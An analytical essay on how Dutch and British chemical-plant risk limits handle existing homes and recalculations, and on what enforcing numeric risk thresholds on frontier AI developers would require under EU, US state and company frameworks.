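When the Bevi took effect in 2004, thousands of Dutch homes already stood inside the 10^-6 contour of a hazardous site. Municipalities could no longer have approved these homes, but their owners had built them lawfully and the sites had valid permits. The Dutch government set deadlines for public bodies to reduce the risk. Britain mostly leaves such homes in place and relies on the site operator to keep improving safety.

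### Deadlines for existing homes

The clean-up rules in the Staatsblad covered vulnerable buildings, such as homes, schools and large offices. Article 17 gave the authorities three years to end any location-based risk above 10^-5 a year. Article 18 required them to reduce the risk to 10^-6 as soon as possible, and no later than 1 January 2010. For common installations such as LPG filling stations, the authorities applied the distances in the tables instead of a calculated risk.

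If homes had already stood at X, outside the invented plant, where the risk was 2.5 × 10^-6 a year, the three-year deadline would not have applied, and the authority would have had until 2010 to secure the shut-off valve. In the meantime, Article 24 would have let the company change its plant as long as the risk at X did not rise. If the risk there had been above 10^-5 a year, the company could not have expanded without bringing it down to that level.

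If a builder later put up homes under an old zoning plan, the clean-up duty for them began when the building permit became final.

Scattered homes, small offices and other less vulnerable buildings had no clean-up deadline, because the government thought the cost to society would be disproportionate. An isolated farmhouse could stay at a risk of 2 × 10^-5 indefinitely, while the authority had three years to protect a row of houses at the same risk.

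The government preferred safety measures at the plant. If these were not enough, the authority had to weigh keeping the company against buying the homes, by agreement or expropriation. A company could also buy a few homes itself. The minister could give an area a later deadline or let it keep its existing risk, but only if that risk was at most 10^-5, the company had already done everything reasonable, and an important interest made the exception necessary.

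If a municipality used the three-year exception in Article 8(3) to approve new homes before a safety measure was in place, in principle it had to pay any costs at the plant beyond the normal ones. At X, the municipality might therefore have had to pay for the valve.

### When the calculation changes

A plant can also fail the limit without changing. Companies that submit safety reports update them at least every five years, and a new report may show different contours because analysts have learned more about the risk. Article 20 applied when new knowledge led the minister to change the calculation rules. If the new rules put a vulnerable building above 10^-5, the authority had three years to bring the risk below that value, or five years if the value exceeded was 10^-6. The government set the five-year deadline after VNO-NCW, the Dutch employers' federation, objected that new insights could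 have drastic consequences for companies.

Suppose that the plant has its valve, so that the risk at X is 0.9 × 10^-6, and that new rules double the standard frequency of accident B to 2 × 10^-6 a year. The risk at X becomes:

2 × 10^-6 × 0.2 + 2 × 10^-6 × 0.5 = 1.4 × 10^-6 a year

The authority would then have five years to bring the risk back to 10^-6, for example by having the company cut the frequency of accident B by 40%. If no measure at the plant could achieve this, the authority would have to consider measures at the homes. The five-year period ran from the date the minister's new rules took effect, so a new study alone would not start it.

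New knowledge could also lower the calculated risk. The company could then apply to use the difference for an expansion, which the authority would test against 10^-6 in the usual way.

### What the clean-up would cost, and who would pay

The government estimated the number of affected sites in 2004, before most of the work had begun.

| Type of site | Sites in the country | Sites with vulnerable buildings inside the 10^-6 contour | Estimated cost |
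|---|---|---|---|
| LPG filling stations | About 2,200 | 550 | €110 million to end LPG sales at all 550 |
| Major-accident sites | About 250 | 25 to 30 | €20 million to clear about 100 homes, or up to €45 million for further safety measures |
| Stores for packaged chemicals | 320 | 25 | €8 million to clear 35 to 40 homes, or €25 million for further safety measures |
| Ammonia cooling systems | About 1,000 | About 10 | €5 million for safety measures |

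At the major-accident sites and chemical stores, clearing homes would cost less than half as much as making the sites safer. The memorandum in the Staatsblad states that homes had to be cleared where reasonable measures at the site were not enough and clearance was cheaper than further measures. A family could therefore lose a house that had stood there lawfully because a safer plant would have cost more.

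Filling stations were different because they had so many neighbours. The government counted about 3,650 vulnerable buildings, mostly homes, inside their 10^-6 contours. Clearing them all would have cost some €730 million, assuming the average of about €200,000 per building implied by the estimates for major-accident sites. Ending LPG sales would have been far cheaper, although it would have eliminated several hundred jobs.

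Most of the homes near major-accident sites were beside two companies. The government expected the existing chlorine process at one of them to end before 2010. It gave an agreement to move chlorine production from Hengelo, in the east of the country, as an example of a possible solution.

A company could claim compensation for losses from a stricter or withdrawn permit if it could not reasonably be expected to bear them. The state paid if the award followed the ministry's guidelines. A filling station that also sold petrol and diesel could claim only for the LPG part of its business. When an authority changed the zoning plan and then bought out homes, the owners received full compensation.

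Owners of undeveloped land had a weaker claim, because if they should have foreseen the restriction when they invested, they had accepted the risk and received nothing. The government expected few successful claims because it had published its safety policy in detail in 1996. It planned to spend no more than €207 million on the whole clean-up. It hoped that consultation would make compensation unnecessary in many cases, though not for most LPG stations.

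The authorities did not meet the 2010 deadline everywhere. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2013), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government reported that almost 22% of the industrial cases that needed a clean-up still did not comply. The responsible authorities had all taken action after a formal request from the national inspectorate. Because the duty fell on these authorities, a company could keep operating lawfully after the deadline until an authority changed or withdrew its permit.

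### The LPG stations

The urgent clean-up was larger than the government first thought. Early estimates put only 40 to 50 LPG stations in breach of the 10^-5 value. A closer look in 2003 found vulnerable buildings within 25 metres of almost 200 stations. The ministry treated 25 metres as the 10^-5 distance for an average-sized station. It set aside €15 million for the 100 stations that also had a group-risk problem and another €15 million for the rest.

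These stations had to comply by 27 October 2007, three years after the Bevi took effect, according to VROM-Inspectie's *Sanering LPG-tankstations*, a 2006 progress study by the environment ministry's inspectors. Meeting the 10^-6 value was the larger task. The Staatscourant (2005), the Dutch government gazette, reported that 400 stations had a problem with location-based risk and 548 needed attention for group risk.

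Much of the danger at LPG stations comes from the road tanker that delivers the gas, because a fire can heat the tank until it bursts. Heat-resistant cladding slows the heating and gives the fire service more time. In 2005 the government and the LPG industry agreed on both the use of cladding and smaller safety distances. By making deliveries safer and moving the line inwards, they could bring hundreds of stations into compliance without closing them or moving homes or pumps.

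In 2010, after an advisory council published a report on the calculations, members of parliament asked whether the government would have them redone. The minister answered that the methods did not urgently need changing and that doubts about their validity should not delay the remaining clean-ups (Tweede Kamer, 2010). Stability mattered to station owners and neighbours who were waiting for a decision. But correcting the calculation could have created new clean-up duties, and the Hazardous Substances Council's LPG example suggests even a modest correction could have moved the line a long way.

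Three years later the government kept the larger distances after all. The responsible state secretary, Mansveld (2013), wrote that most stations met them even without counting the cladding on tankers. For the few that did not, she was preparing a solution that counted the cladding Dutch tankers already had, to avoid an "unnecessary" clean-up. She concluded that nearly all stations met the safety standards in practice. This conclusion depended partly on cladding, which reduces the real risk but would not protect neighbours if a tanker without it made the delivery.

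The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Milieu returned to smaller distances in a draft regulation and held a public consultation on it from December 2015 to February 2016. The ministry's explanation of the draft, *Wijziging Regeling externe veiligheid inrichtingen milieubeheer; verkleinen afstanden LPG-tankstations* on Internetconsultatie.nl, describes the LPG stations as a long-standing problem. The ministry combined the shorter distances with an agreement called a Safety Deal and a circular on how far the effects of an accident could reach, and presented the package as a solution that everyone involved could accept.

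RIVM's *Effect of risk reducing measures on safety distance of LPG filling stations* (2022) recalculated the distances, focusing on safety while a tanker fills the station's tank. RIVM's *De kans op verladingsincidenten bij bevoorrading van LPG-tankstations* (2025) re-examined how often accidents happen during these deliveries, so that the government could update the official calculation rules. Homeowners and station owners near the line therefore still cannot be sure it will stay where it is.

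### Britain after Buncefield

In December 2005 an explosion and fire at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, badly damaged property outside the site, especially industrial premises close to the boundary. HSE's ordinary matrix allows small workplaces even that close to a site.

HSE consulted on stricter advice in 2007, and the responses supported it. The resulting rules, set out in HSE's *Land use planning advice around large scale petrol storage sites*, apply to COMAH sites that store petrol in upright tanks more than 5 metres high and fill them at more than 100 cubic metres an hour. A site is exempt if an enclosed overflow system takes spilled petrol to a safe place, so an operator can sometimes avoid the stricter planning zones by improving its equipment.

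Around the other sites, HSE added a fourth zone, the development proximity zone, which extends 150 metres from the bunds (walls around the tanks to contain spills). The inner, middle and outer zones end at 250, 300 and 400 metres, or further out if the site may also store other dangerous substances. HSE also added a sensitivity level 0 for places that people do not normally occupy.

| Sensitivity level | Development proximity zone | Inner zone | Middle zone | Outer zone |
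|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Do not advise against | Do not advise against | Do not advise against | Do not advise against |
| 1 | Advise against | Do not advise against | Do not advise against | Do not advise against |
| 2 | Advise against | Advise against | Do not advise against | Do not advise against |
| 3 | Advise against | Advise against | Advise against | Do not advise against |
| 4 | Advise against | Advise against | Advise against | Advise against |

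Level 0 is a narrow category that includes open car parks for up to 500 cars, minor access roads, and storage buildings where at most three workers are present at once and people spend no more than two hours in any 24. HSE excludes multi-storey car parks, partly because they could confine a petrol vapour cloud and make an explosion worse.

HSE also dropped two of its usual concessions in this zone. It normally ignores a small part of a site that crosses into a stricter zone, but here it objects if even one occupied building is inside the 150 metres. It also objects to any extension that people would normally occupy, however small. HSE may make an exception for the depot's own buildings, such as a control room built to withstand a blast, because it can use its COMAH powers to check that the operator protects the staff.

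The stricter rules apply only to new development. Suppose a company employs 60 people in a two-storey building 140 metres from the bunds. HSE would now advise against permitting that building, but the company can stay, with no deadline to leave and no offer to buy it out. If it applied to add an office for three people, HSE would object to the office while the existing 60 employees kept working next door. Their protection depends on what the depot's operator does under COMAH.

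### The student flats in Wolverhampton

A planning authority in Britain can revoke a permission it has granted, but it has to pay compensation. In 2007 a developer applied to Wolverhampton City Council to build four blocks of student flats near an LPG storage site, according to Keymer (2012), in *Case Preview*. Estates Gazette's *R (Health and Safety Executive) v Wolverhampton City Council* reports that the flats were to stand within 100 metres of the site and that the council granted permission against HSE's computer-generated advice.

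HSE asked the council to revoke or change the permission under section 97 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990. By then, the developer had finished three blocks but had not started the fourth. Revocation does not affect work already done, and anyone with an interest in the land can claim compensation from the authority, according to Estates Gazette. The council refused, partly because of the compensation it might owe for all four blocks.

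HSE challenged the refusal in court. The Court of Appeal found it irrational that the council had not considered stopping only the fourth block, and ordered the council to decide again. But the majority held that the council could take the cost of compensation into account in its new decision. HSE appealed against that part of the ruling.

According to Landmark Chambers' *Supreme Court give judgment in planning revocation compensation case* (2012), the law had been unclear because a judge in an earlier case, Alnwick, had ruled that authorities could not consider the cost of compensation. In the UK Supreme Court's *The Health and Safety Executive v Wolverhampton City Council* (2012), all five justices rejected HSE's appeal. Lord Carnwath reasoned that a public authority spends public money, so it generally must consider whether the cost of an action is proportionate to its aim and whether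 it could achieve the same aim more cheaply. He described section 97 as a power to "buy back" a permission, which makes the price a natural consideration.

Lord Carnwath concluded that compensation can be relevant to revoking a permission even though it is irrelevant to deciding an application. The Act requires authorities to consider "material considerations" in both cases, but he held that a consideration is material if it is relevant to the particular power being used. Refusing an application does not carry the same liability, so the cost matters only once the permission exists. He added that difficulty in estimating the compensation was no reason to ignore it.

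The ruling makes sense for public finances, but it makes an early mistake harder to correct. The danger to students is the same before and after the council grants permission, but afterwards the council has a financial reason to let the building go ahead. HSE doesn't, because it does not pay the compensation. The cost need not decide the outcome, though. Compensation for the fourth block alone could be much lower than for all four, and stopping that block would still keep a whole building of students from moving in near the gas.

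### A plant that no longer passes

In Britain, the doubled frequency of accident B would also raise the risk of a dangerous dose for a resident at X, from 0.58 to 1.08 cpm under the earlier assumptions about shelter and with the valve in place. X would move from the outer zone to the middle zone, where HSE advises against estates of more than 30 homes. If an estate of 60 homes already stood there, nobody would have to move. If the developer had built only half of it, the council could revoke permission for the rest, but it would have to weigh the compensation.

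Under COMAH, the operator would have to reconsider its safety measures, because any measure against accident B would now prevent twice as many deaths. But the ALARP duty sets no deadline for reducing residents' risk to a stated level.

Under the Bevi, the same residents would have had such a date. The authority could consider cost when choosing between changing the plant, ending an activity and buying homes, but it could not leave a risk above the limit value because of cost alone. Buying the 60 homes at €200,000 each would cost €12 million. If an affordable measure cut the frequency of accident B by 40%, the authority would avoid that expense and the residents could stay.

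The Dutch approach gives existing residents a stronger claim to protection but makes each change to the calculation more expensive. If raising the estimated accident frequency could oblige the government to buy homes or compensate companies, it has a reason to delay the correction. HSE can make its planning zones stricter at much lower cost, as it did after Buncefield, because existing buildings do not have to comply.

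## Which risk limits bind AI developers now?

The European Union and three American states regulate the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. None has set a maximum probability of harm comparable to the Dutch limit of 10^-6 a year for homes. Developers mostly set their own limits, usually according to what a model can do, without stating how likely it is to harm anyone.

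### Two kinds of threshold

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood of a specific harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that an AI system may not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a set amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

A capability threshold is a stated ability of a model that triggers required safeguards or a halt. One example is the ability to give someone usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon.

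Developers mostly use capability thresholds because they can test a model's abilities before release. To estimate the risk, they would also need to know how many people want such a weapon, how skilled those people are and how well society could defend itself. Governments hold some of this information as secret intelligence, while developers know more about how people use their models.

A model's abilities are only a rough guide to its risk. A model that anyone can download is more dangerous than an equally capable one that only vetted laboratories can use, just as a tank beside a town can kill more people than an identical tank beside a field.

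### From a risk limit to a capability test

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds. A company that sets each capability threshold separately may accept much more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. Choosing the acceptable risk in advance also makes it harder for the company to accept whatever risk a model poses once the model is ready to sell.

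Under one proposal, a company or regulator would first choose the risk threshold, then model how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm. Analysts can then look for abilities that would push the risk above the threshold and safeguards that would keep it below.

Suppose a regulator decided that a model may add at most 0.001 a year, or one in 1,000 years, to the frequency of cyberattacks that cause $1 billion of damage. In this invented example, criminals without the model make 20 serious attempts a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing that much damage:

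20 × 0.0001 = 0.002 a year

Analysts expect that a model able to carry out a whole attack unaided would raise the number of attempts to 30 and double the chance of success:

30 × 0.0002 = 0.006 a year

The increase of 0.004 is four times the risk threshold, so the developer would need safeguards that remove at least three quarters of the increase before releasing a model with this ability. The ability to carry out a whole attack becomes the capability threshold, and testers can check for it without repeating the risk calculation.

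The result depends heavily on the estimates. If some experts thought the model would leave the chance of success at 1 in 10,000 and others thought it would raise that chance to 1 in 1,000, the increase could range from 0.001, which is the threshold, to 0.028, 28 times the threshold.

Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them until risk estimates are more reliable. A company that exceeded a threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. It would still rely mainly on capability thresholds.

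They also warn that a risk threshold gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. A regulator could require outside assessors, or have different people estimate each step toward an attack. For a biological weapon, one assessor might estimate the chance that terrorists acquire the material and another the chance that they release it.

### Doubts at the 2025 summit

At the AI Action Summit in 2025, the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute brought AI developers together with representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants doubted that AI could have limits like those in aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI models are new and constantly changing, there have been few incidents to learn from, and people can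 use the same model for many purposes.

Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. The reply is fair, since the Dutch rules for chemical plants also relied on sparse data about vessel failures. But misuse of AI is harder to estimate than vessel failures in one respect, because criminals can change their methods when a developer adds a safeguard.

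Some participants warned against applying the same standard to every danger when the strength of the evidence differs. Cybercrime has a long record, while the danger of AI systems acting outside human control is newer. Their warning is in tension with the argument that a common unit, such as expected deaths, would help companies divide their safety spending sensibly. A regulator could use the same unit for both dangers but demand a larger safety margin where the evidence is weaker.

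The participants also noted that a precise number can hide a value judgement about how much harm is acceptable. The Dutch 1% rule also hid such a judgement.

### Newer models that produce numbers

Researchers have since begun to build AI risk models that resemble a QRA. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides each scenario into how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to succeed, and how much harm would follow. The result can be an estimate such as expected annual damage of more than $1 billion.

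*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks. The researchers collected estimates through a Delphi study, in which experts typically answer, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They also experimented with language models that simulate experts, because human panels are hard to scale up. Simulated experts might agree because they learned from the same texts, so their agreement would be weak evidence that an estimate is accurate.

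Analysts can partly check a cyber model against actual losses. If it predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and yearly losses hardly change, they know to review it. They cannot check a model of a catastrophe that has never happened in this way.

For such cases, *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that analysts alternate between imagining plausible catastrophes and estimating their probabilities and losses. The paper acknowledges that nobody can list every relevant event. The total could therefore be too low even if every estimate were right.

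These works offer ways to calculate risk, which a regulator could use to choose a limit. The cyber report suggests that regulators could define risk thresholds using estimates of expected harm. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still described risk modelling for frontier AI as at an early stage and the limits of expert estimates as underexplored.

Some developers already rate risks with numbers that are not probabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a framework that scores each hazard from 1 to 64, based on factors such as likelihood, severity and ease of detection. A score of 32 on this scale does not mean twice as many expected deaths as a score of 16. The evaluators gave the framework 0% for defining its method precisely and 9% for its risk modelling overall, because it did not explain how the developer arrived at the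 scores.

### Who can stop a model

The current rules differ mainly in whether anyone outside the company can intervene.

| Rule | Maximum probability of harm | Who assesses the risk | Who can stop or restrict a model under the rule | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | None | The developer, with checks by the European Commission | The developer or, through a formal request, the Commission | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
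| Illinois law | None | The developer, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | The developer | State penalties |
| New York and California laws | None | The developer | The developer | State penalties |
| White House accord | None reported | The company, with an outside auditor | The company | No legal penalty |
| OpenAI's framework | None for the Critical level | OpenAI | OpenAI | No penalty under the framework itself |
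| Anthropic's policy | None for the decision to pause | Anthropic | Anthropic | No penalty under the policy itself |

### The European Union

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model does so if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. This threshold measures computing power and only roughly indicates danger. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the rules' safety chapter expected the duties to apply to about 5 to 15 companies and warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years.

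Developers of these models must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They can use a voluntary code to show that they comply, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), although following it is not conclusive proof. A company that signs the Code agrees to:

- estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, in words such as "unlikely" if it prefers
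- define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached
- add a safety margin for uncertainties, such as users finding a way around the safeguards
- proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

If the risks are not acceptable, the company must take appropriate measures before it proceeds. These can include delaying or restricting the release, withdrawing the model or adding safeguards, followed by another assessment. The company must also tell the Commission's AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable and what could invalidate that conclusion.

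The Code therefore has a rule for stopping, but each company chooses the threshold at which it applies. Two companies with equally capable models could set their tiers at different levels and both comply if they justified their choices. A Dutch chemical company cannot choose its own limit value. The Code also does not require a developer to wait for the regulator's conclusions before releasing a model, whereas a COMAH operator must wait for its regulator's conclusions before starting a new site.

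The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists its powers to demand information, access models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate. It may also request safety measures if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The AI Office can first discuss the problem with the provider, and the Commission can legally bind the provider to any commitments it offers.

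Like the COMAH power to shut down a site with seriously deficient safety measures, these powers depend on a judgement about the evidence rather than a fixed probability. A company could argue that its own risk estimate was reasonable, and the Commission would have no official figure to compare it with.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. The office's ability to examine the answers thoroughly depends partly on its staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose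 models.

### Illinois, New York and California

The three state laws mainly require developers to disclose how they manage risk. Illinois adopted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and update it every year, report on new models before deployment and hire independent auditors annually. Developers must also report critical safety incidents.

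Illinois's frontier AI safety law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Akerman compares the law to American securities rules because it makes companies disclose information and leaves others to judge it. On its face, the law does not let Illinois decide which models are good or bad.

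The auditors check whether a developer follows its own framework. They can report a developer for leaving out a safeguard against cyberattacks that its framework requires, but a developer can pass the audit by following a framework that allows too much risk.

New York and California also require safety frameworks, but neither requires yearly outside audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers start registering in November 2026, according to 2026 reports by WXXI News and Mondaq. Registration lets the state identify which companies to supervise, but does not limit the risk from their models.

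Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to act as a national standard, since developers will offer their models both in these states and elsewhere. If so, Illinois's audits could influence how companies behave across the country.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

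The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, 2026). An auditor's criticism could still embarrass a company or persuade its board to delay a model. Illinois law, by contrast, will require large frontier developers to have an audit.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's own limits

OpenAI's framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. On 1 September 2026 the company named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

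Crossing the threshold therefore led to restrictions on access but did not prevent a release. This may be sensible if the restrictions work, because people can still use the model for other purposes. But OpenAI decided both that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient, and the Critical label is not a measure of the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026). The decision to pause now depends partly on competitors, though a model's danger to the public does not fall because another company has a similar one.

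The argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful competitor. But if every developer reasons this way, none will pause while the race is close. Koessler and colleagues foresaw a similar problem if companies' risk estimates included the added risk from models they expect competitors to release. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to do so.

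Companies can also change their policies quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Version 3.0 replaced it nine months later. A company that has signed the EU Code must explain such changes and send the new framework to the AI Office within five business days. The Illinois auditors will check whether a developer follows its framework, so a developer could avoid breaching a promise by first removing that promise from the framework.

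## What would it take to enforce a numeric risk limit on AI?

A Dutch municipality can refuse new homes where the risk is above 10^-6 a year because the law already defines the harm, sets the limit, prescribes the calculation and specifies which decision depends on the result. The plant's permit caps what the site may hold and requires the safety measures that the calculation assumes. Inspectors check them, and other rules cover existing homes. A numeric limit on AI would need a counterpart for each of these elements.

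Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk, companies have to demonstrate that their products are safe enough, and inspectors return to check. AI developers, by contrast, mostly governed themselves. Koessler and colleagues also drew on aviation, nuclear power and shipping for their proposals. The step-by-step comparison with chemical plants below is inferred from the plant rules, except where it names a source.

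### Defining the harm and the people exposed

California and New York come closest to defining the harm in law. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises their definition of a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The definition specifies which risks developers are to manage, but sets no limit on how often such an event may happen.

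A limit would also need to specify which harms count and over what period. Koessler and colleagues suggest that it could cover direct harm, such as an attack by a criminal who used the model, and exclude indirect effects such as lost jobs. A one-year period would suit company planning, but a terrorist group might take several years to develop a biological weapon. A limit that counted only the first year's harm would leave out an attack with that weapon.

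The people exposed to a risk are harder to identify for AI than for a nuclear plant. American nuclear regulators consider the risk to individuals within 1 mile of a power plant and to the population within 50 miles. Koessler and colleagues think an AI limit may not need a geographic boundary, because developers serve customers worldwide and a cyberattack can hit any connected system.

### Why societal risk would have to carry the weight

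An invented example shows what happens if a regulator applies an individual-risk limit to a global hazard. Suppose that AI causes a disaster once in 1,000 years on average, that it kills a million people, and that everyone in a world of 8 billion is equally likely to be among them. The individual risk is:

10^-3 × 10^6 / (8 × 10^9) = 1.25 × 10^-7 a year

If an AI system were expected to kill 1,000 people a year, with the risk spread evenly across the world's population, each person's risk would be one eighth of the Dutch limit for homes, so every home on Earth would meet the limit.

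The disaster would exceed a societal-risk limit. If we extend the British line of 10^-2/N to a million deaths, it allows such an event once in 100 million years, and the disaster is 100,000 times more frequent. HSE designed its criterion for a single industrial site, so the comparison cannot establish what the limit for AI should be. But it shows that only a societal measure reflects a danger spread across the whole population.

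The plant rules are hard to copy for AI because their firmest limits apply to individual risk at a particular place. A global hazard has no risk contour, so an authority cannot protect people by keeping their homes outside it. An AI regulator would have to enforce a limit on societal risk, and Dutch and British plant regulators mostly left societal risk to judgement.

The regulator's task would be easier for AI in one respect. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, and each release is a single decision that a regulator could approve or refuse, whereas societal risk around a plant depends on many separate decisions about what to build nearby.

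### Who sets the level

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set a risk threshold. Companies now make most of these choices, often without stating them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores one developer 7% on setting a risk tolerance, because its framework implies an accepted level of risk through capability thresholds but doesn't state one. The evaluators wanted the framework to set a maximum for each kind of risk, preferably with a probability and a severity.

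A public body could not simply copy a number from another industry. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 10^-6 to 10^-11 a year, depending on the industry and country. Shipping regulators instead worked out how much benefit society should get for each death it risks, using a ratio derived from aviation, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. This would work less well for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

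Experts have also not settled which thresholds would be appropriate for advanced AI or how to set them. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements on thresholds and still describes both questions as unclear.

Even a risk limit that a parliament had debated would raise a question of consent. Dutch voters can change the limit that protects Dutch homes, but if the United States set a limit for its AI developers, people in other countries would bear much of the risk without being able to vote on the limit.

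### What a licence would cover

An AI licence could work like hazardous substances consent and state what a model may do, who may use it and how much computing power they may give it. The regulator would assess the most dangerous use the licence allows, as HSE assesses the full permitted quantity.

Restrictions on access to a model would take the place of distance from a plant. Anterola and colleagues multiply a model's expected harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's servers and lower if only vetted customers can. It can be higher than 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

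They estimate that, if publicly available, a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the world's losses from cyberattacks. To bring this below $1 billion, the developer would have to restrict access enough to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. Most of the inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, and the calculation leaves out how AI helps defenders. Their only firm conclusion is that the added losses from public access would exceed $1 billion a year, and they do not claim that any existing restriction achieves the reduction.

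Access restrictions are also less dependable than distance because they work only while the developer maintains them. A kilometre of empty land protects people even if the plant's operator is careless. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without the restrictions. Further copies are just as capable, whereas an ammonia cloud becomes less dangerous as it spreads.

Regulators would also struggle to measure what they had licensed. An inspector can read the level in a tank, but a model's abilities depend on how people use it. Anterola and colleagues propose a test in which a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten, while earlier models never did. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. Success also kept rising as testers allowed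 more computing, with no sign of levelling off. A model that failed every test before release could therefore succeed later for a customer who used more computing. A regulator would have to cap the computing that customers may use, or test well above the cap.

### Conditions, inspection and recall

An AI licence would have to require the safeguards that the risk calculation assumes, as the permit did for the invented plant's shut-off valve. These could include identity checks on customers, filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring, and security for the model's weights. Inspectors would need to know how often the identity checks accept a false identity and how often users evade the monitoring.

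Anterola and colleagues describe their proposed minimum standard for cyber abilities as "verifiable now but not yet enforceable". Outsiders can already run the attack test, but no body enforces a common standard across developers. California penalises developers only for breaking the developer's own framework. The European Commission can demand information and evaluate models, but it has no common maximum to enforce.

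A valve wears out at a fairly predictable rate, but people try to defeat AI safeguards and can share any method that works, so a successful test may mean little three months later. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, who generally agreed that analysts should update a risk model when the evidence changes, not only on fixed dates. A new kind of attack or a much more capable AI model could prompt an update. Jackson, Raman and colleagues also warn against letting the same organisation sell services to a developer and later audit that developer.

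The risk figure would have to govern a particular decision, most naturally releasing a model, expanding access to it or starting a large training run. A rule based on COMAH would bar a developer from releasing a model until a regulator had reached its own conclusions about the risk.

Models already in use would need a separate rule. If new evidence raised the estimated risk of a model that runs on the developer's servers, a regulator could order the developer to restrict it immediately, which would be much quicker than the Dutch clean-up. But nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Society could only strengthen its defences, for example by repairing vulnerable software or screening orders for synthetic DNA. A regulator would therefore have good reason to demand a larger safety margin before a developer publishes a model's weights.

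### A case that the number cannot decide

Suppose all these steps are in place, and the regulator sets a limit of 10^-5 a year on how much one model may add to the frequency of attacks that kill 1,000 or more people. In this invented case, analysts estimate:

- 100 serious attempts a year to use the model for such an attack
- a 0.01 chance that each attempt gets usable help from the model
- a 10^-4 added chance of catastrophe when an attempt gets usable help.

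The added risk is:

100 × 0.01 × 10^-4 = 10^-4 a year

This is ten times the limit, so the regulator would seem to have grounds to refuse. But suppose each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. The true figure could then be anywhere from 10^-7 (a hundredth of the limit), if all three are too high, to 10^-1 (10,000 times the limit), if all three are too low.

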